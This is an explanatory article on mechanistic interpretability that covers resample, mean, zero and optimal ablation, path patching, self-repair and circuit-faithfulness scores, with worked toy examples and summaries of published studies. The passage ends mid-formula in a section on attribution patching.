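# Resampling tests of whether a model is right because of the intended mechanism

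## What does it mean to be right because of the intended mechanism?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Because training measures only this match, two networks can give the same correct answers on the examples but compute them in different ways, and the difference may appear only when the inputs change. Resampling tests are experiments to find out which way a given network uses. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces some of its intermediate results with those from another input, and checks whether the answer is still correct. These tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by how its internal parts work.

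### Networks as graphs

A computational graph is a diagram of a calculation, with nodes for the computations and edges showing which results feed into which computations. Every network has such a graph, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as the full causal account of how the network turns an input into an output. A node's activation is the value it takes when the network runs on a particular input. Researchers choose how finely to draw the graph, so a node may be a single neuron, a group of neurons or a whole layer.

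Many of these networks are transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the residual stream. It is a running sum that starts with a vector representing the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one position assigns a weight to each position up to and including its own, collects information from the vectors there in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so an experimenter can replace one head's contribution and leave the other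 terms of the sum unchanged.

The induction head is a standard test case. In a text of the form "A B … A", where the letters stand for any tokens, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in small transformers with two layers of attention. A head in the first layer attends mainly to the preceding token, and so records at each position which token came just before. The induction head, in the second layer, attends to a position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies the token at that position into the prediction. At the second A, the matching position is the one that holds B. As a hard test, the researchers used a sequence of randomly drawn tokens repeated three times, which is unlike ordinary writing, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

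The same network can make some of the same predictions another way. The direct path from a token's vector to the output can store which tokens commonly follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If a text has already mentioned Barack Obama, the stored statistic and the induction head both make "Obama" more likely after the next "Barack", so the correct prediction alone does not show which of them produced it. The stored statistic does not help with predictions on random tokens.

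### Intended functions and shortcut functions

The intended function is the input-output rule that the designers wanted the network to learn, on all inputs that matter. A shortcut function matches it on the training distribution, the population of inputs that the training data came from, but differs from it elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its performance fell to chance because it had learned where stars appear but nothing useful about what they look like.

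At least three rules fit those training pictures. A model could classify them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on pictures made the same way cannot show which rule a model uses. Accuracy on a distribution is the probability that the output is right for an input drawn from it, so two functions that give the same output on every input the distribution can produce have the same accuracy. They also match on any other score that depends only on outputs. A larger test set of the same kind only measures the shared score more precisely. Outside toy examples, the rules seldom agree perfectly (some photographs do show cows on beaches), so a large sample may reveal a small difference in their scores. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain systematic regularities of this sort, and that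 collecting more data does not remove them.

Their examples from practice include image classifiers that recognised cows on grass but failed when the cow stood somewhere unusual. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a language model that refuses a request does so because the request is toxic or because of something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. They expect the first kind of refusal to generalise far more safely.

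One remedy is to build inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers. For example, randomizing the sizes of the stars and moons makes the pixel-counting rule fail. This works well when the tester has thought of the shortcut and can make the inputs, but a tester who has not noticed the metal token will not think of removing it. Resampling tests use ordinary inputs and check for the same difference inside the network, though they require access to the activations and some idea of which components do what.

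An unexpected mechanism is not always a shortcut. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. It also lists a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face) by using a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves that few people would think of using for sums. The fish detector fails when the fish is in the water. A network that added every pair of numbers correctly by Fourier transform would compute the intended function by a mechanism its designers had not foreseen. Evidence about mechanism is therefore indirect evidence about function, and it is most informative when the mechanism relies on a feature, like the fingers, that may not always accompany the right answer.

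### A worked example

Suppose every input has a shape *s* and a background *c*, each either 0 or 1, and the correct label is *s*. In training, *s* and *c* are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. Two networks contain the same two components. Component A reads the shape and has activation *s*, and component B reads the background and has activation *c*. The shape network outputs A's activation and the background network outputs B's, so both are right on every training input.

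Ablation means replacing a component's activation to see whether the behaviour depends on that component. In a resample ablation, the replacement is the component's activation on another, randomly drawn input. To apply this to B, the experimenter independently draws a base input and a source input, then runs the network on the base input with B's activation taken from the source input. The shape network still outputs *s* and is right every time. The background network now outputs *c′*, the background of the source input, which is independent of the base input's shape and matches it with probability 1/2, so accuracy falls to 50%. The experimenter has to average over many pairs of inputs, because half of the swaps replace an activation with an identical one and change nothing.

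Real networks often combine evidence, as does a conjunction network, which outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1. This network is also perfect in training. With B resampled, it is always right when the base input has *s* = 0 and right half the time when *s* = 1, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

| Network | Normal run | B resampled | A resampled | New inputs where *s* and *c* differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
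| Shape | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Background | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Conjunction | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

The last column explains the third. A reads only the shape and B reads only the background, so running the network with *s* from the base input and *c′* from the source input is equivalent to giving it an input with shape *s* and background *c′*. In half of the swaps, *s* and *c′* differ, which puts the network in a state that no training input could have produced. Each figure for B is the average of the network's accuracy on familiar inputs and on conflicting ones. The swaps therefore show how the network would treat conflicting inputs even when the experimenter has none.

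This result depends on the example having a separate component for each feature. If a single component read both features, swapping it could not separate them. And since *s* and *c* never differ in training, the three middle columns would look the same if A read the background and B the shape. The swaps therefore identify the component that matters, but which feature it reads is an assumption of the example.

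### Unrelated computation and local reasons

A component's computation is "unrelated" to a relationship, which in the example is that the output equals the label, if the relationship holds just as often when the component's activation comes from an independently drawn input. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022), a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes this from the stronger claim that the network makes no use of the activations. If the stronger claim were true, replacing the activations with enormous numbers would leave the behaviour intact, but in practice this would destroy it. Under the weaker claim, the network may rely on the activations having their usual range and spread, but the behaviour doesn't depend on any information they carry about the particular input.

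The two equally accurate networks differ in whether "output equals label" holds for a local reason, meaning that a small part of the computation is enough to make it hold, whatever the rest does. In the shape network, the path from *s* through A to the output is enough to make the output equal the label, even when the rest of the graph is filled with activations from random inputs. The path through B in the background network is just as short, but it gives a local reason only for "output equals background". For the output to equal the label, backgrounds must also agree with shapes, and no part of the network makes that true. That agreement comes from whatever process generated the inputs, perhaps a photographer who always shot one kind of object in the same studio.

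The idea comes from a harder case in *paulfchristiano's shortform*, where the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a model that simulates part of the world and answers a person's questions about it. Suppose the simulation includes two facts, P and Q, where P causes Q, such as overnight rain and a wet pavement. Suppose it also produces what a camera would record. The person expects answers about P and Q to fit together in a certain way. The intended function takes P and Q from the simulation and translates each into the person's terms. A bad function works out what the person would conclude from the simulated camera footage and reports that. In training, where the person's conclusions are sound, both functions give answers that fit together as expected.

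The two functions' answers fit together for different reasons. One can confirm the intended function's fit by examining only the link from P to Q and the two translations, even if everything else in the graph is nonsense or independent samples. The bad function's answers fit together only for the range of footage that the simulated world produces, and that footage has the right correlations because P really did cause Q earlier in the graph. Confirming this fit means following nearly the whole graph, and paulfchristiano takes the extra work as a bad sign about the function.

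He offers this line of thought without an experiment and notes a complication. A person who firmly believes that rain wets pavements may give matching answers about the two whatever the footage shows, in which case the bad function also has a local reason for that relationship. He replies that some other expected relationship will then depend on the footage, because the person's beliefs also predict what the camera records, and arbitrary footage would violate those predictions. If he is right, a single relationship with a local reason is weak evidence for the intended function, and one has to examine many relationships.

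### Every test has a hypothesis behind it

Choosing which activations to replace expresses a view about how the network works. Redwood Research bases its method on the observation that to explain a network is to state which activations one can resample without affecting the behaviour. Formally, a hypothesis is a simpler computational graph together with a map from each of its nodes to the network node that plays the same part. Under the hypothesis, network nodes outside the map are unimportant. In the worked example, the simpler graph might have one intermediate node, "shape", mapped to A, with B left out. The experimenter can then resample B, and the shape network passes while the background network fails. If the hypothesis instead maps "background" to B and leaves out A, the results are reversed.

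The background network's score of 100% with A resampled therefore does not count in its favour. The score supports a true description of the network, in which shape plays no part, and the designers must then judge whether they wanted such a network. Swapping activations cannot show which function they intended. Geirhos and colleagues similarly concede that people expect their star-and-moon classifier to go by shape, but that nothing in the training pictures specifies this.

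A hypothesis that every node is important permits no replacement of this kind, so it cannot fail the test. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues want a good explanation to use as little of the graph as possible, as well as to be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the network really uses. When a hypothesis that does permit replacements fails, the test does not show why. Sharkey and colleagues note that the researcher may have misjudged what a component does or divided the network into the wrong components. The result also depends on the replacement value. Mueller and colleagues warn that using an activation from another input, a constant such as zero, or added noise can make different components look influential.

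## Why swap in an activation from another input rather than zero or an average?

An ablation usually replaces a component's activation with zero, its average value or, as in the worked example above, its value on another input. Here *A*(*x*) is the component's activation on input *x*, and *f*(*x*, *a*) is the network's output when it runs on *x* with that activation set to *a*. The source input *x′* is drawn independently of *x*, and E is the average over many such draws.

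| Ablation | Output on base input *x* | Result if *f* = *a*² and *a* is +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | *f*(*x*, *A*(*x*)) | 1 |
| Zero | *f*(*x*, 0) | 0 |
| Mean | *f*(*x*, E[*A*(*x′*)]) | 0 |
| Resample, averaged over source inputs | E[*f*(*x*, *A*(*x′*))] | 1 |

Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the rest of the network once, while resample ablation runs the rest of the network on each activation and then averages the results. The two methods give the same result when the output is a linear function of the activation *a*, but many steps in a network are nonlinear.

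The last column shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the activation is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the rest of the network squares it. The output is always 1, so the activation's sign, the only thing that varies, has no effect. Resampling sometimes flips the sign, but the output stays at 1. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, a value it never normally takes, and the output falls to 0. An experimenter relying on mean ablation would wrongly report that the component's information matters.

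### Redwood Research's arguments for resampling

One of Redwood Research's three reasons for preferring resampling is that a component may never produce zero or its mean activation. For example, if a component's activation consists of two numbers, and its values across many inputs form a ring in the plane, their mean lies in the empty middle. Training didn't optimize the later layers to handle such values, so their outputs may not be meaningful. A resampled activation is always one that the component produces on some input.

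A fixed value can also raise or lower the measured performance. Suppose a model predicts a number and contains a module that is unimportant on the data under study, but setting the module to its mean happens to make the predictions larger. Mean ablation then increases the error on examples where the model usually guesses too high, which makes the module look useful, and reduces the error where the model usually guesses too low, which makes the module look harmful.

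A fixed value also removes variation that the network may depend on. Redwood Research imagines a model with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. The model normally computes its answer from M1 and M2. When dropout removes M2, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean is zero, zero ablation and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropping M2, so the model switches to M3. Performance hardly changes, and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling instead gives the model a normal-looking but wrong value from M2, which the model uses, and performance drops.

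Redwood Research concedes that this example is somewhat unrealistic. Still, it shows that fixed values can make a module in constant use look unused, whereas in the squaring example they make unused information look important.

### False information and optimal ablation

A resampled activation is normal on its own, but it may not fit with the activations around it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes the component's information about the base input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. Resampling does both, and measuring the total damage does not separate them.

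Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant *a*\* that gives the smallest average loss, where loss measures how far the ablated network's output departs from the original. They find this constant by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Since *a*\* also conveys nothing about the input, any extra damage from another such replacement must come from spoofing.

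Li and Janson applied this to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences that end with one of two names. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. By this measure, more than four fifths of the loss caused by resampling a typical component came from false information. Mean ablation came closer to the minimum than resampling did, despite its faults in the squaring example.

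This is a serious objection to using resampling to measure how much a component contributes, but a weaker one to using it to test whether a component is irrelevant. If the behaviour doesn't depend on the information, replacing it with false information does no harm either, so resampling is a stricter test than removing the information. A drop in performance then shows that the information has some influence, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much the network would lose without it.

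Optimal ablation also gives a different result for M2, which would again look almost unimportant. The constant that hurts performance least would be at or near zero, because zero activates M3. This result is correct if the question is how well the model could do without M2, which is how Li and Janson define importance, but not if the question is whether the model is using M2 now.

### Scores that change with the method

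Researchers often test a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to carry out some task by itself, by ablating everything else and scoring how well the network still performs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored circuits published by other researchers using different ablations.

One of these circuits, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the entire model gave roughly 33% accuracy, the same as guessing among the three sports. When Miller and colleagues tested the circuit by resampling everything outside it, its score fell to 0%. The source prompt always named a player of a different sport, so the replacement activations pushed the model towards one particular wrong answer.

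That extreme figure comes from how the inputs were paired. If the three sports were equally common and the source player were drawn independently, a model that just named the source player's sport would be right a third of the time. Strictly, resample ablation uses independent draws, but many experiments called that use source inputs chosen to have a different answer. A score of 0% in such an experiment can mean that wrong information from outside the circuit overrode the circuit, so it does not prove that the circuit carries no information. The researchers who found this circuit were trying to locate where the recall happens, and Miller and colleagues do not count the result against them.

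The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. In the original test, which mean-ablated whole attention heads, 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one survived. Resampling the heads instead gave systematically lower scores. Ablating the individual connections between heads gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does. Scores for individual prompts varied widely under every method.

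Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit must perform. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer that a program called Tracr compiled from a known algorithm. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position number, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that number, so the circuit must include the connection, but resampling replaces the number with an identical one, so the circuit can omit it. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on models of this kind because the methods used resampling while the answer key assumed zero ablation. After Miller and colleagues changed the key and adjusted two of the methods to work on single connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

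*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling keeps whatever is constant across the source inputs and replaces the rest with values from another input. The choice of source inputs therefore matters as much as the choice of method. If every available picture had the same background, resampling the component that detects backgrounds would change nothing, even in a network that classifies by background alone.

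### Comparisons on larger models

In more recent models, the choice of ablation sometimes matters a lot and sometimes hardly at all. In 2026 an independent researcher studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The feature is a pattern of activity, identified by a second network, that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing one attention head cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that this head drives it. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead raised the activity by 7%, and the apparent circuit disappeared. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling.

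Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much closer agreement between zero ablation and mean ablation. They removed circuits from five models with two to four billion parameters and measured accuracy on six tasks, such as addition and science questions. Across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of whole heads and layers, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of single neurons. The main conclusions held under both methods. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the five heads most important for school mathematics problems lowered the score on them by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3.

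These two comparisons removed a limited set of components and kept the rest. Results differ between replacement methods more often when experimenters keep a small circuit and ablate the rest. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits that complete the documentation of computer functions by swapping in activations from altered prompts, then tested them under mean ablation. The circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the method grows with the number of connections ablated. That would make sense, because each replacement disturbs the model slightly and the disturbances accumulate. It does not explain the Gemma-2-2B result, where a single head was enough, though that experiment measured an internal feature, not the final answer.

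The comparisons in which the methods agree do not include resampling. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) did include it, and it usually did the most damage. Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Ablating half of its attention neurons reduced this to 48% with zero ablation, 50% with mean ablation and between 18% and 27% with resampling. The source inputs were random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which are poor substitutes for other examples of the same task. The result shows how harmful a large amount of false information can be, but it does not fairly test resampling as Redwood Research intends it.

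### Self-repair

All these tests assume that the rest of the network carries on as before when one component changes, but often it does not. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with seven billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct measure is how much the layer's own contribution to the running sum raises the score of the model's preferred answer. The ablation measure is how far that score falls when they resample the layer's output using 15 other prompts.

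For most prompts and layers, ablation showed the smaller effect, even though it removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute much more than usual. Some late MLP layers (which process each position separately) normally lower the preferred answer's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Researchers call this compensation self-repair or the Hydra effect.

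The finding weakens one of Redwood Research's arguments. In the example of M1, M2 and M3, the backup exists because of dropout, and resampling avoids triggering the backup. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, but it still compensated for resampled activations.

Part of the compensation comes from a normalisation step that rescales the running sum to a standard size before a transformer produces its output. If ablation makes the sum smaller, this step enlarges whatever is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only this rescaling could compensate. Zeroing the head could increase the model's preference for the right answer, although the head had been supporting that answer.

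Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute most of the effect to components that oppose one another all the time. They gave four models with seven to nine billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values described by a dose λ, where +1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. A later component's contribution to the verdict then followed a straight line,

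contribution = *own* + γλ,

where *own* is the part that does not depend on the neurons and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call those 52 counterweights. They work against the verdict in the normal run, and their opposition weakens as the signal does, so nothing has to switch on. Zero, mean and resample ablation each apply some dose, but the data set its size, and it differs from one pair of statements to the next.

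Other researchers describe backups that are nearly inactive until something fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main heads of the indirect-object circuit. The model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. In the same circuit, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could reach behaved as counterweights, so the two groups disagree about how dormant the backups are. Both processes may happen together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As it did, the backup response grew and the suppression by other heads nearly disappeared.

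Because of self-repair, an ablation that does no harm is evidence only that the answer stays correct without this component's information. The component may still have supplied most of the answer in the normal run. Simple redundancy has the same effect. Suppose three components each detect the background of a picture and the network's output follows the majority. Resampling any one of them leaves the training accuracy at 100%, so a tester who tried them one by one would wrongly conclude that the network uses none of them. Resampling all three from independent inputs lowers the accuracy to 50%.

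The remedy is to ablate components together, but there are soon too many possible groups to test. Gong and colleagues narrow the search by first removing a known set of components, then ranking every other component by how much the effect of ablating it has grown. On the indirect-object circuit, this ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model and 50% for guessing. They also prove that no score based only on the intact model is reliable, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical until something else is removed. Their method requires the experimenter to already know part of the mechanism.

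## How does path patching test which route the information takes?

A component's output can reach the answer by several routes. An attention head adds its result to the residual stream, so replacing its activation changes both the final sum and the input to every later layer. Ordinary ablation measures all these effects together, including any self-repair. Path patching replaces the activation only along chosen paths, where a path is a chain of edges through the computational graph. Along all other paths, the component keeps its value from the base input.

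Suppose component A feeds component B, which computes 3A, and the output is 2A + B. On the base input, A is 1, so B is 3 and the output is 5. On the source input, A is 0, so the output is 0. Replacing A everywhere with its source value lowers the output from 5 to 0, which shows that A matters but not how its value reaches the output. Patching only the direct path sets A to 0 in the term 2A and keeps B at 3, so the output is 3. Patching only the path through B recomputes B from A = 0 and keeps A = 1 in the term 2A, so the output is 2. The direct path therefore accounts for 2 units of the 5-unit drop, and the path through B accounts for 3.

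*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two structures that look the same under a test that replaces A everywhere. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and amplifies or cancels it. Patching the direct path changes the output only in the second structure.

### The algorithm

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for language models. Their version measures how one attention head, the sender, affects a later component, the receiver, without going through any other head. It takes four runs of the network:

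1. Run the network on the source input and save every activation.
2. Run it on the base input and save every activation.
3. Run it on the base input again, but give the sender its source activation and hold every other head at its base activation. Record what the receiver would get as input.
4. Run it on the base input once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after the receiver respond as usual. Compare the output with the ordinary run.

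Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route that passes through them. Wang and colleagues recompute the MLP layers, so their "direct" paths include routes through those layers. In the small example, with A as sender and B as receiver, step 3 records A = 0 as B's input. Step 4 then computes B = 0, keeps A = 1 in the direct term, and outputs 2.

### The indirect-object circuit

The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the difference between the two scores averaged 3.56. For source inputs, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence pattern but used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

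They worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct path from each head to the output revealed three heads that strongly favour the right name. These "name movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. They then looked for what directs the name movers' attention. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from its own position with a key from each position it can attend to, and it then copies a value from the positions that match. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries revealed four earlier heads that reduce their attention to "John". Those four rely on heads that detect that "John" is repeated.

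The four steering heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence. To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that changed only one of the two. Reversing the position lowered the model's preference for the right answer from 3.55 to −0.99, which means the model favoured the wrong name. Using a random name lowered it only to 2.45, so position was the more important signal.

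The final circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including the backup heads described above. Together they find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. In the table, *F*(M) is the average preference for the right name in the full model, *F*(C) is the preference when they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit, and "∖K" means that they also ablate the heads in a set K.

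| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | *F*(C) is close to *F*(M) | Difference of 0.46, or 13% of *F*(M) |
| Completeness | *F*(C∖K) is close to *F*(M∖K) for every set K of circuit heads | Close for random sets and whole groups, but a search for bad cases found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of *F*(M) |
| Minimality | For every head, there is a set K such that removing the head as well as K changes the preference | Every head changed it by at least 1% of *F*(M) |

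Completeness matters because a network may contain two copies of the same circuit, each faithful on its own. Removing the known copy from both the circuit and the model reveals the other, because the model still works and the circuit does not. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads. It was closer to the full model on faithfulness, differing by only 0.1, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete. The larger circuit does better, but it failed the search, so it also leaves out something the model uses.

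The rule also suggests where the model should fail. In the test sentences, the name that occurs once is always the indirect object. Wang and colleagues broke this link by adding a sentence about Mary having a good day before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occur twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have come up with these passages without knowing the circuit. Still, a test of mechanism should provide this kind of evidence. The model partly relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, and it makes more mistakes when that feature is missing.

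### Scoring a claim about paths

Wang and colleagues patched one sender at a time. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to test whether a behaviour depends only on a given set of paths. If it does, the output will stay the same when every other path carries the source input.

Paths share nodes, so the experimenter has to separate them before giving them different inputs. Consider a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its result to its input:

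*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path to the output. Treeification copies the shared nodes so that each appearance can have its own value:

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

Important paths receive the base input, and all the other paths receive the same source input. If the other paths received different source inputs, a later node might get a mixture that no single input could produce.

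To score a hypothesis, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how far the patched output is from the original on each pair of inputs and average the result. This is the average unexplained effect. The average total effect is the same measurement when every path receives the source input. Then

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect ÷ average total effect).

In the small example, suppose the hypothesis is that only the path through B matters. Patching the direct path changes the output from 5 to 3, while patching everything changes it from 5 to 0. The hypothesis therefore leaves 2 out of 5 unexplained and explains 60% of the effect.

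This score averages the sizes of the errors, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel as they can in Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score, which compares two averages. If a model is usually right and very confident, the proportion explained makes even a poor hypothesis look good, because feeding the model the wrong input does so much more damage.

### Induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the standard account of induction heads, described in the first section, is far from complete. They tested it on a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, using 100,000 passages of web text, and measured the change in loss on each next token. A score of 0% means a hypothesis does no better than treating every path through the two induction heads as unimportant.

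| Paths treated as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account: the query and value come straight from the tokens, and the key comes through the previous-token head | 28.2% |
| The same tokens may also arrive through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| The query and key may also depend on the last three tokens | 55.2% |
| One head's key may also depend on the token it would copy | 73.5% |

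Each failure suggested what to change next. Allowing the extra routes in the second row raised the score for the value alone from 64.1% to 86.2%, and for the query alone from 48.7% to 72.6%. The score for the key hardly changed, which suggested that the heads were matching more than one preceding token.

For the last change, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual passages to see where the patched model did worse than the original. It often did worse on names, such as "Newport", that had already appeared in the passage. They proposed that one induction head also does something cruder, "parroting", which makes a token more likely just because it has occurred before. The standard account of induction heads doesn't cover parroting. Even the final hypothesis leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

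### A number task in GPT-2

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", with N between 0 and 100, which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. To find the heads that use the value of N, they patched the paths through each of the 144 heads with activations from a prompt containing a different number. Two heads recovered 72.8% of the effect, and eight recovered 98.0%.

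Adding random noise to the input instead made more heads look important. For example, the probability that the model would continue with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5% with noise in the input to one head, but only to 88.0% with a different number patched in. That head probably carries the information that N is a number, but not its value. A source input that changes only the value of N can separate these two roles.

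A high score does not show that the list of paths is complete. In the earlier example of three background detectors and a majority vote, a hypothesis that names any two of the detectors scores 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that the result holds only for the inputs they tested, since paths that cancel out on those inputs may not cancel out on others.

### Breaking a correct run and restoring a corrupted one

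The experiments so far start with a clean prompt, on which the model behaves correctly, and insert activations from a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. It shows which activations are necessary, because the behaviour breaks without them. Denoising does the reverse, inserting clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt to show which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour.

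The two directions can give very different results. In the table, B is again 3A, A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and only the direct path from A is patched.

| Output | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean run with the direct path corrupted | Corrupted run with the direct path restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A + B | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| A × B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger of 3A and B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

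An experimenter who only breaks correct runs will miss redundant paths. For example, when the output is the larger of two equal values, the direct path is sufficient but not necessary. An experimenter who only restores corrupted runs will miss paths that have to work together, as when the output is a product and the direct path is necessary but not sufficient.

Restoring a late component can also hide the steps before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back the right answer, because its clean value already contains the results of the earlier steps. The model also needs the head, but restoring it alone does nothing.

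Corrupting everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and corrupting the circuit tests whether it is necessary. Neither test shows that the circuit is the only mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises researchers for calling a set of components "the" mechanism because patching them changes the behaviour, when other routes might work equally well.

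Self-repair can even reverse which of two groups of heads appears more important. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that corrupting the name movers in the indirect-object circuit had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When they repeated the test with various later components held at their clean values, so that those components could not compensate, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60. Freezing the other heads in step 3 of path patching serves the same purpose.

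### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each patch by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this step with the ACDC algorithm. It starts at the output and works backwards, corrupting one edge at a time. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted and drops out of the circuit. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. However, ACDC's results depend heavily on the corrupted prompts, and it failed under some settings.

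ACDC needs a separate run for every edge. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead:

change in output ≈ (new activation − old activation) × gradient,

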